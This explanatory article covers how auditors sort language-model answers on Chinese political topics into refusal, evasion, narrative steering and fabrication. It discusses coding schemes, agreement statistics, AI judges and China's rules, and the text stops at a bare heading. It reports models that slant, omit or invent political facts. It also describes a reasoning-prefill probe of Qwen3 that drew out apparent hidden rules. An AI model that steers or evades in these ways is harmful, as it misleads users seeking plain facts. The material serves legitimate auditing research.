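# How audits tell refusal, evasion and narrative steering apart in language models

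## What refusal, evasion and narrative steering are

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue a piece of writing by training on a very large body of text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions. People use these models much as they use encyclopaedias and search engines. On politically sensitive subjects, some models decline to answer, some respond without answering the question, and some give a fluent account that matches a government's position. Auditors, mostly university researchers, journalists and think tanks, put sets of questions to the models, sort the answers and try to work out what produced them. Most published work concerns models from China, where the law requires developers to restrict political content, but the same methods work on any developer's models.

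### One question, six answers

The answers below are invented examples of how a model could respond to the question "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" Liu was a Chinese writer who called for political reform and an end to single-party rule. The Chinese government imprisoned him, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | Liu Xiaobo (1955–2017) was a Chinese writer and critic of one-party rule. A court sentenced him to eleven years in prison in 2009, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize the next year. |
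| Refusing | I'm sorry, I can't discuss this topic. |
| Evasive | Liu Xiaobo was born in Changchun, studied literature and taught in Beijing. People hold different views of his work. |
| Steered | Liu Xiaobo was a criminal who broke Chinese law by inciting subversion. Foreign forces gave him a prize in order to interfere in China's internal affairs. |
| Fabricated | Liu Xiaobo was a marine biologist who mapped the coral reefs of Hainan. |
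| Honestly ignorant | I have no reliable information about a person of that name. |

A refusal openly declines to give the substance asked for. An evasion neither declines nor addresses the question. It may change the subject, stay vague or, as in the table, give true details about Liu but omit his politics, prison sentence and prize, which are the main reasons people ask about him. Narrative steering is a substantive answer that advances one party's account over the documented record. The steered example contains a true statement, since a Chinese court did convict Liu of inciting subversion, but it counts as steering because it presents the government's case as the whole story. Fabrication replaces the true answer with false content, whether or not the falsehood favours anyone.

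Real answers can be hard to classify. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) report that one Chinese model described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology, which is a fabrication. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, then praised the rule of law. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet lawfully to keep it clean. Pan and Xu class the reply about the internet as avoidance, but a different reader could fairly call it steering. Auditors therefore write coding rules and check that coders agree.

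Terms differ between studies too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish "hard censorship", which covers refusals and entirely off-topic replies, from "soft censorship", the omission of important points. A hard-censorship rate therefore includes some answers that count as evasions under the definitions above, so it is not directly comparable with another study's refusal rate.

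### Three questions in turn

An auditor needs to find out what a model's answer does, whether the model contains the missing information, and whether someone intended the result. The auditor can settle only the first of these from the text of the answer.

The reply "I have no reliable information about a person of that name" would be correct from a small model whose training data rarely included Liu's name. A model that its developer had trained to avoid Liu could return the same words. Noels and colleagues count a similar reply, that the model has no access to actual data on people, as a refusal.

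Researchers disagree about how to classify fabricated answers. Pan and Xu treat a completely wrong answer as a signal of censorship, because it withholds the correct information and makes it harder to find. They accept that such an answer can come from blocking or from hallucination, where the model invents something plausible because its training text had little on the subject. Noels and colleagues leave hallucinations out of their count of refusals, because a provider is unlikely to steer its model towards them on purpose. The choice depends on what the auditor wants to measure. A reader who is told that Liu was a Japanese scientist is misinformed whatever the cause, but the answer alone is poor evidence that anybody planned it.

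Even when a model doesn't know a fact, the gap may be deliberate. Pan and Xu point out that decades of online censorship have left little Chinese text about subjects such as protests, and Chinese developers also have to filter their training data.

Steering poses the opposite problem, because the slant may be plain even when the developer had no part in it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared an open collection of web text with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of the collection. Among documents naming political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. The researchers then gave Llama 2 13b, a small American model, extra training on such news. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese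 were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The state wrote those articles to persuade newspaper readers, but a company that collects them with the rest of the web may not intend to slant its model. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional.

An auditor who concludes that a slant was deliberate still has to establish who introduced it, because it may not have been the company. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users. xAI said an employee had made a change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of the company's policies (Newsday, 2025).

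Refusals also have innocent causes. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that o3-mini-high, OpenAI's American model, also declined about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Many of the prompts were harmful requests that merely had a Chinese setting. Naseh and colleagues therefore separate "global censorship", which other developers' models share, from "local censorship", which is specific to one model and reflects its owner's policies. Comparing a model with others rules out many false alarms, but a behaviour found in only one model can still be an accident of its training.

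### Scripted replies and installed worldviews

Some slanted answers are little more than stock text triggered by a few topics. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Naseh and colleagues found that on some subjects it left the reasoning blank and then gave a standard text. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

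An installed worldview is a slant that training or instructions have given a model and that shows across many topics and phrasings, including on questions nobody could have prepared for. To distinguish it from scripted answers, auditors need to ask questions far from the expected ones. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, tried this in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and a "community with a shared future for mankind", a slogan of Xi Jinping's. Kimi did something similar in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, whichever country the question named.

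The bias reaches well beyond a few taboo subjects, although questions about cuisine or geography got ordinary answers unless they concerned Taiwan. About 68 percent of the answers that CEIAS flagged as biased were complete diversions that barely mentioned the country in question. This looks more like a script with a very broad trigger than an installed worldview. A full worldview would also colour answers that do discuss Australia, and CEIAS's scale would have missed some of those because it measured only the insertion of Chinese material.

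### Where a behaviour sits and what an auditor can reach

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a slant can enter at any of them. Lin (2026) describes these stages in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment from a huge collection of text. Post-training then teaches it how to answer, using example answers and human ratings. Both stages alter the same weights, the numbers that make up the model, and Lin stresses that post-training is not a filter that can be removed from an otherwise neutral model. Developers then add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) and often filters that check inputs and outputs.

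| Place | How a slant gets in | What would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | One side's account is common, or facts are missing | The training text itself, which commercial developers seldom publish |
| Post-training | Example answers and ratings reward one account | The weights from before and after post-training |
| System prompt | Instructions tell the model what to say or avoid | The prompt's wording, or the same model run without it |
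| Filter | A separate program blocks or replaces the answer | The same question put to the model with the filter absent |

Training text can carry a slant in many languages besides Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur, and a substantial share in several other languages with little text online. A system prompt, which is added after training, can change overnight, as happened in the Grok incident. VentureBeat reported that xAI responded by publishing its prompts so that outsiders could review every change.

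Auditors have three levels of access. Most people see only the chat product, where weights, system prompt and filters act together and an odd answer could come from any of them. A programming interface, which lets software send questions to the model directly, usually removes part of the product, though the company that runs it may add its own instructions. CEIAS sent its questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to various hosts, and warns that the same prompt may get a different answer by another route. At these two levels, auditors can run only behavioural tests, which rely only on the auditor's questions and the model's answers.

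Auditors can examine open-weight models more closely, because anyone can download the weights, run the model with no outside filter or hidden prompt, and inspect what happens inside it. When Naseh and colleagues ran R1 on their own machines, it still gave the political replies, so DeepSeek's website could not be the only source of them. Running the model locally did not show which stage of training had produced these replies. To find that out, an auditor would want the version from before post-training, or the training text.

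An auditor without access to the weights can still infer something about the source of a refusal from its form. Noels and colleagues assume that an error message, or one identical apology in reply to many different questions, comes from a filter, and that a refusal worded differently each time comes from post-training. The assumption is reasonable, but a model can also memorize a fixed reply, as R1's stock answers on Taiwan suggest.

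### What the user can see

A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a steered answer gives no sign of what it leaves out. Pan and Xu argue that the people most exposed are those who ask a model for basic background, because they cannot notice what is absent, whereas users who already know the politics often ask such questions only to test the system. Waight and colleagues add that a model separates a claim from its source. Someone reading a party newspaper knows that it belongs to the party, but a sentence from that newspaper looks like neutral reference text when it appears in a chatbot's answer.

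Counting refusals alone can therefore be very misleading. Naseh and colleagues assembled about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and other models did not treat as unsafe. Only 2.7 percent drew an open refusal, while the other 97.3 percent drew a stock pro-government reply. Even these figures understate the variety of censorship, because the study identified it by blank reasoning and so could not detect slanted answers that R1 produced after reasoning. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected, by pointing to official channels or hedging heavily, in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, warns that a model that passes a refusal-based audit "may be maximally steered".

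### The Chinese rules

China's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), date from July 2023 and took effect that August. Article 4 of the English text in AGORA, an archive of AI law, requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with violence, obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, with prosecution where a crime is involved.

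Article 2 limits these rules to services for the public in mainland China. They don't cover someone in Europe who runs a downloaded Chinese model, but that person still gets whatever the developer trained into the weights to comply.

The filing system has grown quickly. CEIAS reports 611 services and 306 apps for November 2025. By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the internet regulator's latest notice of filings, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator also runs campaigns. According to its report on one in 2025, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources and other firms improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The most recent campaign targeted false information, vulgar or violent material, impersonation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China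 cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Politics is not on that list, but the operators of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot still tightened their review of training and output content.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how a developer can demonstrate compliance. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a full translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the standard covers three of the four places where a slant can enter. Developers must filter all training text and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard suggests safety fine-tuning as a way to improve the model's answers. Developers must also screen what users type with keyword lists or classifiers.

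The standard requires at least 90 percent of sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which begin with subversion and harm to the national image. It defines the content under test as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so adding a filter afterwards should not be enough to pass. A separate clause requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. To check this, the developer builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. An assessor draws at least 300 from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and at most 5 percent of the second.

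The bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by having the model refuse everything near politics. The model has to answer questions on these subjects while avoiding the listed risks. A steered answer does both, but so does a short, bland one, and the standard does not require propaganda. The refusal thresholds may also put less pressure on developers than they appear to. They are in an appendix marked "for reference", CSET doubts how far China can enforce the stricter provisions, and CEIAS thinks companies probably write the harmless questions themselves.

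## Sorting answers into categories and checking that coders agree

To count refusals, evasions and steered answers, an auditor needs a written rule for each and evidence that different coders apply the rules the same way. Published coding schemes range from a list of six phrases to a rubric about 540 lines long. Coders using them agree closely on which answers are refusals, but much less on which are evasive or steered.

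### Rules for refusals

The simplest scheme searches for stock phrases. Pan and Xu first had people read the models' output and pick out the wording that refusals shared. Their program then counted an answer as a refusal if it was no longer than 100 characters and contained one of six Chinese phrases, including those for "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". The limit keeps out long answers that happen to include an apology. The rule matched human and AI judgements of non-response more than 90 percent of the time, and anyone can rerun it and get the same count.

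This rule, though, misses a refusal that lectures the user for 200 characters, because the answer is too long, and it counts an honest "I do not know" as a refusal. It also misses evasions and steered answers. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a phrase search misses in models that accept pictures as well as text. The search found 73 percent of open refusals but only 4.6 percent of the answers that advanced the Chinese government's account.

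Noels and colleagues can find error messages and stock replies by counting, but refusals whose wording varies have to be read. For those, they gave an AI judge the model's answer and a Wikipedia summary and asked whether the two described the same person, or whether the answer was a refusal. The judge catches refusals that no phrase list would contain, but it also labels some other answers as refusals. It did this when Google's Gemini replied that there were two prominent men named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

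Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, built PSP, a set of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, and sorted the answers into four categories. A complete refusal gives no help. A partial refusal objects but helps anyway, as in "I do not endorse this, but you could...". An answer marked "no refusal" helps without objecting, and a failure is irrelevant or makes no sense. The refusal rate is the number of complete refusals divided by the total number of answers in the first three categories, which excludes failures. An answer that changes the subject may therefore be excluded as a failure, while a fluent steered answer counts as "no refusal". The study deliberately left out slanted framing and omission.

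In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues sort refusals by reason into 16 categories under two headings. One heading covers refusals that cite a rule, such as the law or a person's privacy, and the other covers those that cite an inability, such as a missing skill or missing information. The researchers gave up on making the categories exclusive because a model can have several reasons to decline one request. For example, a text-only model asked for an obscene picture could cite either a rule or an inability. In a political audit, a refusal that falsely cites missing information would also be wrongly classed as an inability.

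### Key facts and omissions

Pan and Xu also checked accuracy, counting an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key components of a correct one. An answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. An answer about *1984* had to identify it as a novel and name George Orwell.

The failures followed three patterns. Refutation disputes the premise of the question, as in the reply about Wei Jingsheng. Avoidance leaves out the main fact, as in the reply about internet censorship. Fabrication replaces the main fact with something false, as in the reply calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. The accuracy coding matched human judgement 83 percent of the time, somewhat less than the refusal rule. It misses slant because it checks only whether the facts are present. For example, it would pass an answer calling Gao Yu a journalist whom the police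 rightly arrested for betraying her country.

Writing key facts for 145 questions is manageable, but Noels and colleagues had 2,371 political figures, so they took the expected facts from the models' own descriptions. An AI judge compared each description with three lists: the United Nations' development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and crimes under international conventions. For each item, the judge recorded whether, according to the description, the person had advanced it, harmed it, both or neither. If at least 80 percent of the models mentioned a crime or achievement, the researchers counted leaving it out as "soft censorship".

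This method scales well, but most models on the panel are Western, and Noels and colleagues warn that it may overstate omissions by non-Western models. Models that write short answers also tend to omit more. The panel rarely agreed where it mattered most for China, reaching a consensus about crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born there. If most models suppress a fact, it never counts as an expected fact.

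### What counts as an evasion

Researchers who study political interviews define evasion by what the question requests. In the psychologist Peter Bull's work, a response is a reply if it gives the requested information, such as a yes or no to a yes-or-no question, or the missing detail for a "who" or "when" question. A response that gives part of the information is an intermediate reply, and anything else is a non-reply. Bull and Kate Mayer's *How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews* (1993) sorted the non-replies of two British party leaders, Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock, into eleven broad types, including ignoring the question, attacking it, making a political point and giving an incomplete answer. Openly declining to answer is also one of the eleven, so non-reply rates in this research include refusals as well as evasions.

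The approach works much better for a question like "How many people died?" than for an open request like "Tell me about Liu Xiaobo," which has no single detail to check for. For an open request, the auditor has to write down beforehand what a fair answer should include.

Even that may not isolate evasion. Yang and colleagues listed expected facts for each of their 200 main pictures, and 84.7 percent of all answers in the study failed the test for including them. Most of these failures were harmless omissions, since the usual prompt asked only for a description of a photograph. The researchers then looked for answers that described the picture correctly, neither refused nor steered, and still left out expected facts. Chinese models gave such answers for 55.3 percent of politically sensitive pictures and 43.7 percent of harmless ones. The gap of about 12 points suggests that these models leave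 out more on sensitive subjects. But such answers are so common for harmless pictures that nobody can tell from a single one whether it was an evasion.

### Scoring the slant

Frank scores steering on a single scale. An answer gets 1 if it gives established facts and several perspectives, 2 if it leans mildly towards the Chinese Communist Party, and 3 if it has a noticeable party perspective but includes some facts. It gets 4 if it dismisses criticism, and 5 if it repeats official talking points and denies established facts. Refusals get 0. One AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 720 answers this way.

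The scale makes models easy to compare, but it has no suitable score for an answer that is vague or simply wrong. It also measures steering only in the party's favor, so it would miss a falsehood that favored the party's opponents. Frank treats the scores as rough rankings, since nobody has checked the top scores against human labels.

Yang and colleagues replace the single scale with six separate measurements:

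- whether the answer openly refuses
- whether it conveys the expected facts without error
- whether it matches what the picture shows
- whether it advances the government's account
- whether it keeps to the language of the prompt
- how long it is

The fourth category, called state-aligned framing, requires both a recognisable technique and a consistent direction. The techniques are endorsement, substitution of a milder term, and deflection. Calling a documented detention camp a "vocational training" centre counts, but stating that a court convicted someone of inciting subversion does not, provided the answer adds no approval. The AI judge must also quote the words that justify its label, so readers can check each decision.

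Scoring refusal and framing separately lets coders record both when they occur in the same answer. One Chinese model, shown a photograph of the 2022 protest banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge, declined to answer because the picture contained "illegal" information, then urged citizens to report such material to the authorities. Under a scheme with exclusive categories, coders could record only the refusal or the framing. The rubric is still weak on evasion, because coders can record it only as missing facts, the same way they record innocent omissions.

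The six invented answers about Liu Xiaobo from the previous section show how much the schemes differ. Applying the published rules to them would give roughly these codes:

| Answer | Phrase search | Key facts | PSP's four kinds | 1–5 steering scale | Six measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answered | Pass | No refusal | 1 | Nothing flagged |
| Refusing | Refusal | Not scored | Complete refusal | 0 | Refusal |
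| Evasive | Answered | Fail | No refusal | No clear place | Missing facts |
| Steered | Answered | Could pass | No refusal | 5 | Framing |
| Fabricated | Answered | Fail | No refusal | No clear place | False facts |
| Honestly ignorant | Refusal | Not scored | Complete refusal | 0 | Refusal |

None of these studies distinguishes refusals from answers that truthfully admit ignorance. Yang and colleagues come closest because their judge also records whether a refusal cites inability or policy, but it can record only the stated reason.

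### How far human coders agree

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 5 percent of answers as refusals, choosing at random. They will still agree on about 90 percent of the answers, because both leave most of them unmarked. Kappa subtracts this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can overcorrect for chance agreement when nearly all answers get the same label. Three human experts labelled the same 200 answers for Yang and colleagues and agreed 99 percent of the time on whether an answer kept to the language of the prompt. Nearly every answer did, so the expected chance agreement was almost as high and kappa was only 0.16. The researchers therefore prefer AC1, a related statistic that uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates.

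Frank's figures come from two people who coded 128 Chinese-language answers. The table compares these figures with those from Yang and colleagues, whose categories are similar but not identical.

| Category | Frank: kappa | Yang and colleagues: raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 | 97.3% | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Propaganda or state-aligned framing | 0.79 | 65.0% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
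| Accuracy or expected facts | 0.68 | 78.0% | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Wrong facts | 0.54 | – | – | – |
| Evasion | 0.40 | – | – | – |

Coders agreed most on refusal in both studies. The large difference in agreement on propaganda probably reflects the material. Frank's sample included models that gave propaganda almost every time and one that never did, so the answers were easy to code. Most of the answers in the other study were picture descriptions, where the slant may depend on one adjective. Kappa depends on the set of answers as much as on the coding scheme, so an auditor can't rely on a value from another study.

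Frank's evasion figure shows this within a single paper. Evasion reached a kappa of 0.93 when two people coded a different set of 96 answers. These coders chose one of eight labels for each answer and put the doubtful cases under "partial factual" and "generic filler", which had kappas of only 0.46 and 0.36. The disagreement had mostly moved to neighbouring labels, but this coding still helps an auditor who only needs a reliable count of clear evasions.

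### How far AI judges agree with people

Reading tens of thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so most large audits rely on AI judges. On Frank's 96 answers, Gemini marked 43 as evasive, and the human coder agreed on 14 of them. The human had put about half of the other 29 under "partial factual", and most of the rest under "generic filler" or "accurate". Gemini apparently misclassified incomplete answers as political avoidance. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, marked 32 percent of the answers as evasive, while the human marked 16 percent. Both judges agreed with the human far more often, almost 90 percent of the time, when they only had to separate confabulated answers, refusals and everything else.

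Yang and colleagues report that their judges matched the human majority 89.2 percent of the time. That figure pools several measurements, including easy ones such as refusal and language, so its large apparent advantage over Frank's result may be misleading. On framing, their main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the majority on 174 of 200 answers, or 87 percent. The majority had flagged only 41 answers, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 79.5 percent. Opus flagged 18 of those 41, plus 3 that the majority had not.

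Frank's judge therefore labeled too many answers as evasive, while Opus missed more than half of the framing. The two studies used different categories and instructions, and Yang and colleagues let their judge flag an answer only when it finds both a technique and a direction. AI judges are not consistently too harsh or too lenient, so auditors have to check their own judge against human coders.

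Some checks compare AI judges only with one another, not with human coders. Yadav and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the majority vote of three AI judges, one of which was GPT-4o. It matched the majority on 86 percent of one model's answers and 97 percent of another's. The judges largely agreed, but they could share a mistake, and GPT-4o's own vote counted toward the majority it was compared with. Finding a suitable judge can also be difficult. Frank screened 20 models for the role, and some refused to classify answers about Chinese politics at all.

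### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If an auditor knows how often a judge errs, the count can be adjusted. Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of truly evasive answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it rightly leaves alone. Frank's human coder found 16 percent of the 96 answers evasive, or about 15, which gives this table:

| | Human: evasive | Human: not evasive | Total |
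|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: evasive | 14 | 29 | 43 |
| Judge: not evasive | 1 | 52 | 53 |
| Total | 15 | 81 | 96 |

The judge correctly flags 14 of the 15 evasive answers, a sensitivity of 93 percent. It correctly passes 52 of the 81 answers that are not evasive, a specificity of 64 percent, and wrongly flags the other 36 percent.

Now suppose that the same judge reads a new set of answers and marks 60 percent as evasive. Yang and colleagues set out the relation between such an observed rate and the true one:

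observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true = (0.60 + 0.642 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.642 − 1) = 0.242 / 0.575 ≈ 0.42

The corrected rate is about 42 percent, so nearly a third of the apparent evasion disappears.

The correction assumes the human labels are correct. That is reasonable for these 96 answers, because a second coder nearly always agreed about evasion, but it would be hard to defend for the 128 Chinese answers, where kappa was 0.40.

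It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the old. Two-thirds of the 96 old answers came from models that Frank had altered internally, and the judges' performance varied by subject. They agreed almost perfectly about Tiananmen but disagreed about the Uyghurs, so an audit with many questions about Xinjiang would need its own check. If the judge flags fewer than 36 percent of the new answers, the formula gives a corrected rate below zero, which is a warning sign that the assumption may not hold.

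Small samples add more uncertainty. With 81 answers in the "not evasive" column, a 95 percent confidence interval for specificity runs from about 53 to 74 percent. The uncertainty in specificity alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 29 to 50 percent.

For comparisons between groups, the judge also has to make errors at the same rate in each group. Opus missed all 6 of the answers from non-Chinese models that the human majority had flagged, but only 17 of the 35 from Chinese models. As a result, Opus's labels exaggerated the difference, showing Chinese models steering 3.2 times as often as the others, compared with 1.6 times under the human majority's labels.

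When a judge misses cases of steering, the formula raises the estimated rate. Opus flagged 10.9 percent of the answers in the whole study, and applying the formula with its error rates on the 200 checked answers would raise that to about 21 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. That description holds where steering is common but can fail where it is rare. Opus wrongly flagged about 1.9 percent of the answers that the majority had cleared, and it flagged only 1.6 percent of the answers from non-Chinese models questioned in English, so false alarms could account for all of those flags.

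### Whether steering has a neutral yardstick

A judge can agree perfectly with human coders and still measure only their politics. It is fairly easy to tell whether an answer is a refusal, but to call it steered, someone has to decide what the facts are. Ozerov (2026) openly builds a viewpoint into the definition of "pro-China lean" in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an article from the testing company Vals AI that scores answers from −1 to +1. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of values. The definition is transparent, but it puts opinions that many people hold, such as preferring order to protest, on the same scale as falsehoods, such as denying a massacre.

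Fixing the expected facts in advance removes some of the coders' discretion, though whoever writes the list of facts still chooses the sources. Yang and colleagues flag an answer only if it favours the official account over facts they wrote down beforehand, so an answer faithful to those facts passes even if it matches Beijing's position. This works well for events, such as who stopped the tanks and where, but less well for questions of status. One of their examples of framing is a description of the flag at the Taiwanese president's inauguration as the flag of "Taiwan Province". The flag's usual name is a matter of record, but no list of facts settles the sovereignty dispute behind the label.

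Matched foreign cases let auditors test whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is neutral. Frank paired questions about Tiananmen with questions about Kent State, where American troops shot students in 1970, and questions about Xinjiang with questions about the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. A model that discusses one government's violence candidly but excuses another's has a double standard, whatever the auditor's politics. Every model scored about 1, the neutral end of the scale, on the foreign cases.

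That result is weaker than it looks, because the scale measures closeness to the Chinese Communist Party's account. An answer that repeated the American authorities' version of Kent State would contain no Chinese talking points and could still score 1. A fair test would measure how closely each answer follows the account of the government concerned. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because the events differ in size and in how freely the press could report them.

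A third safeguard is to use coders of different political views and publish how each of them voted. The three experts who checked framing for Yang and colleagues were all native Chinese speakers working from the same instructions, yet their published agreement figures imply that about 10 percent of the answers were flagged by all three, about 20 percent by at least two, and about 63 percent by at least one. The rate of steering that human coders find therefore depends heavily on how many of them must agree. Von Recum and colleagues, who study refusals, apply a label only once a stated share of annotators has chosen it. An auditor who counts only the answers that coders with opposed politics all flag is much harder to accuse of partisanship, but will miss many subtler cases.

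### What to do with refusals

An auditor can score steering only in a substantive answer, so they have to decide how to count refusals. Frank leaves refusals out of the average. The table shows four models' scores on 16 Chinese-language questions, with approximate recalculations that count each refusal as 0 or as 5, the most biased score.

| Model | Refusals | Left out | Counted as 0 | Counted as 5 |
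|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4.83 | 3.62 | 4.87 |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 0 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 4.33 | 4.06 | 4.37 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 1.83 | 1.37 | 2.62 |

Qwen3-8B is the third most steered of Frank's nine models when refusals are left out, but the fifth when they are counted as 0. Scoring a refusal as 0 makes little sense on this scale, because that rates it as better than a neutral, factual answer, which scores 1.

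Counting refusals as fully biased can instead overstate a model's bias. Frank found that Phi-4-mini, an American model from Microsoft, refused only provocatively worded questions, which looks more like general caution than political loyalty. The rule still raises its score by almost a full point.

Ozerov lets readers choose whether to exclude refusals, score them as 0 or score them as +1. Because the scale runs from −1 to +1, scoring refusals as 0 makes a model that usually praises or criticises the Chinese government look more moderate. The choice matters most for models that refuse often, as DeepSeek's latest model did on political topics.

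Auditors usually leave refusals out, which assumes that a model would have answered the refused questions much as it answered the rest. That is doubtful if it refuses the most sensitive ones. An auditor can avoid relying on this assumption by publishing the refusal rate next to the steering score and checking whether the ranking stays the same under all three treatments of refusals.

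## Audits of public chatbots by journalists

Reporters and press-freedom groups mostly test a chatbot by typing in questions, as an ordinary user would, and then publish the replies. They use far fewer questions than academic surveys and usually report the most striking answers rather than rates. Such a test is good evidence that a chatbot gave a certain answer on a certain day, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens or which part of the product was responsible.

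### A harmless question about China

In February 2026 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, published a test of Qwen3, a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The main question was "What is China's international reputation?" Few people outside China would call that sensitive, and opinion polls offer a factual answer. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that views of China were broadly negative around the world, though improving. Qwen3's answer was an example of narrative steering. It omitted these findings, listed renewable energy, the Belt and Road building programme and the reduction of poverty, and described global views of China as increasingly positive.

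Colville then tried to find out why. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and someone with enough control over the model can write the first words of that reasoning and let the model continue. The China Media Project calls this "thought token forcing". Colville wrote an opening in which the model said it needed to remember its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" (fine-tuning is extra training) and that every answer had to do the following. The opening stopped at the number 1, and Qwen3 filled in the list. Colville repeated the test several times, swapped in three other countries, and also asked about China's human rights reputation.

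| Subject | Rules that Qwen3 wrote |
|---|---|
| China | Be positive and constructive, focus on achievements, avoid criticism, give examples, answer in English |
| China and human rights | Start with the facts, avoid criticism, don't refer to Western countries or their standards, stress progress, be concise |
| United States | Be neutral and objective, avoid emotional language, avoid anything that could pass for a political statement or promote an ideology |
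| Kenya and Belgium | Be neutral and objective, avoid political or sensitive topics |

### Stored rules or a plausible guess

Colville describes the list as instructions that the model applied to itself. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) goes further and says the researchers goaded Qwen3 into laying out its "internal parameters".

The experiment can't support that conclusion. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and this text already asserted that Qwen3 had special training about China. A list of rules is the natural continuation whether or not that training took place.

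Details of the lists also suggest that Qwen3 made up at least some of the rules. A rule to answer in English matches the language of the question, but it makes no sense as a standing instruction for a model that people use in many languages. The same opening also produced rules for Belgium, and Alibaba probably didn't train Qwen3 on what to say about Belgium. The China list came out the same each time, but a model can repeat the same guess. Can Rager and David Bau, whose work inspired the test, had used the method to get a list of forbidden topics from a DeepSeek model, and they got a completely different list when they asked in Chinese.

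Even so, the same opening led Qwen3 to write rules calling for neutrality on three countries and praise for China, so something in the model connects China with praise. The cause could be post-training, favourable text in the pretraining data, or news articles the model was trained on about how Chinese companies handle the subject. If it was the news articles, Qwen3 could write the rules without following them, but its answer to the plain question was as one-sided as the rules would require.

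The difference between the United States and the two smaller countries is much less convincing. Colville notes that the American list had no ban on political or sensitive topics and suggests that this leaves room to criticise the United States, but the list had two rules against political language, which are nearly equivalent to such a ban.

A few more runs would have helped explain the praise for China. If an American model given the same opening also wrote cheerful rules for China, the opening would be the likely source. A neutral opening, such as "Here is my plan for this answer", would show whether the praise depends on the mention of training. The simplest check would be to ask about all four countries' reputations with nothing inserted and compare the answers, since the article compares only the lists. Colville says the method is still being tested, a caution that Axios left out.

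### Whether the language matters

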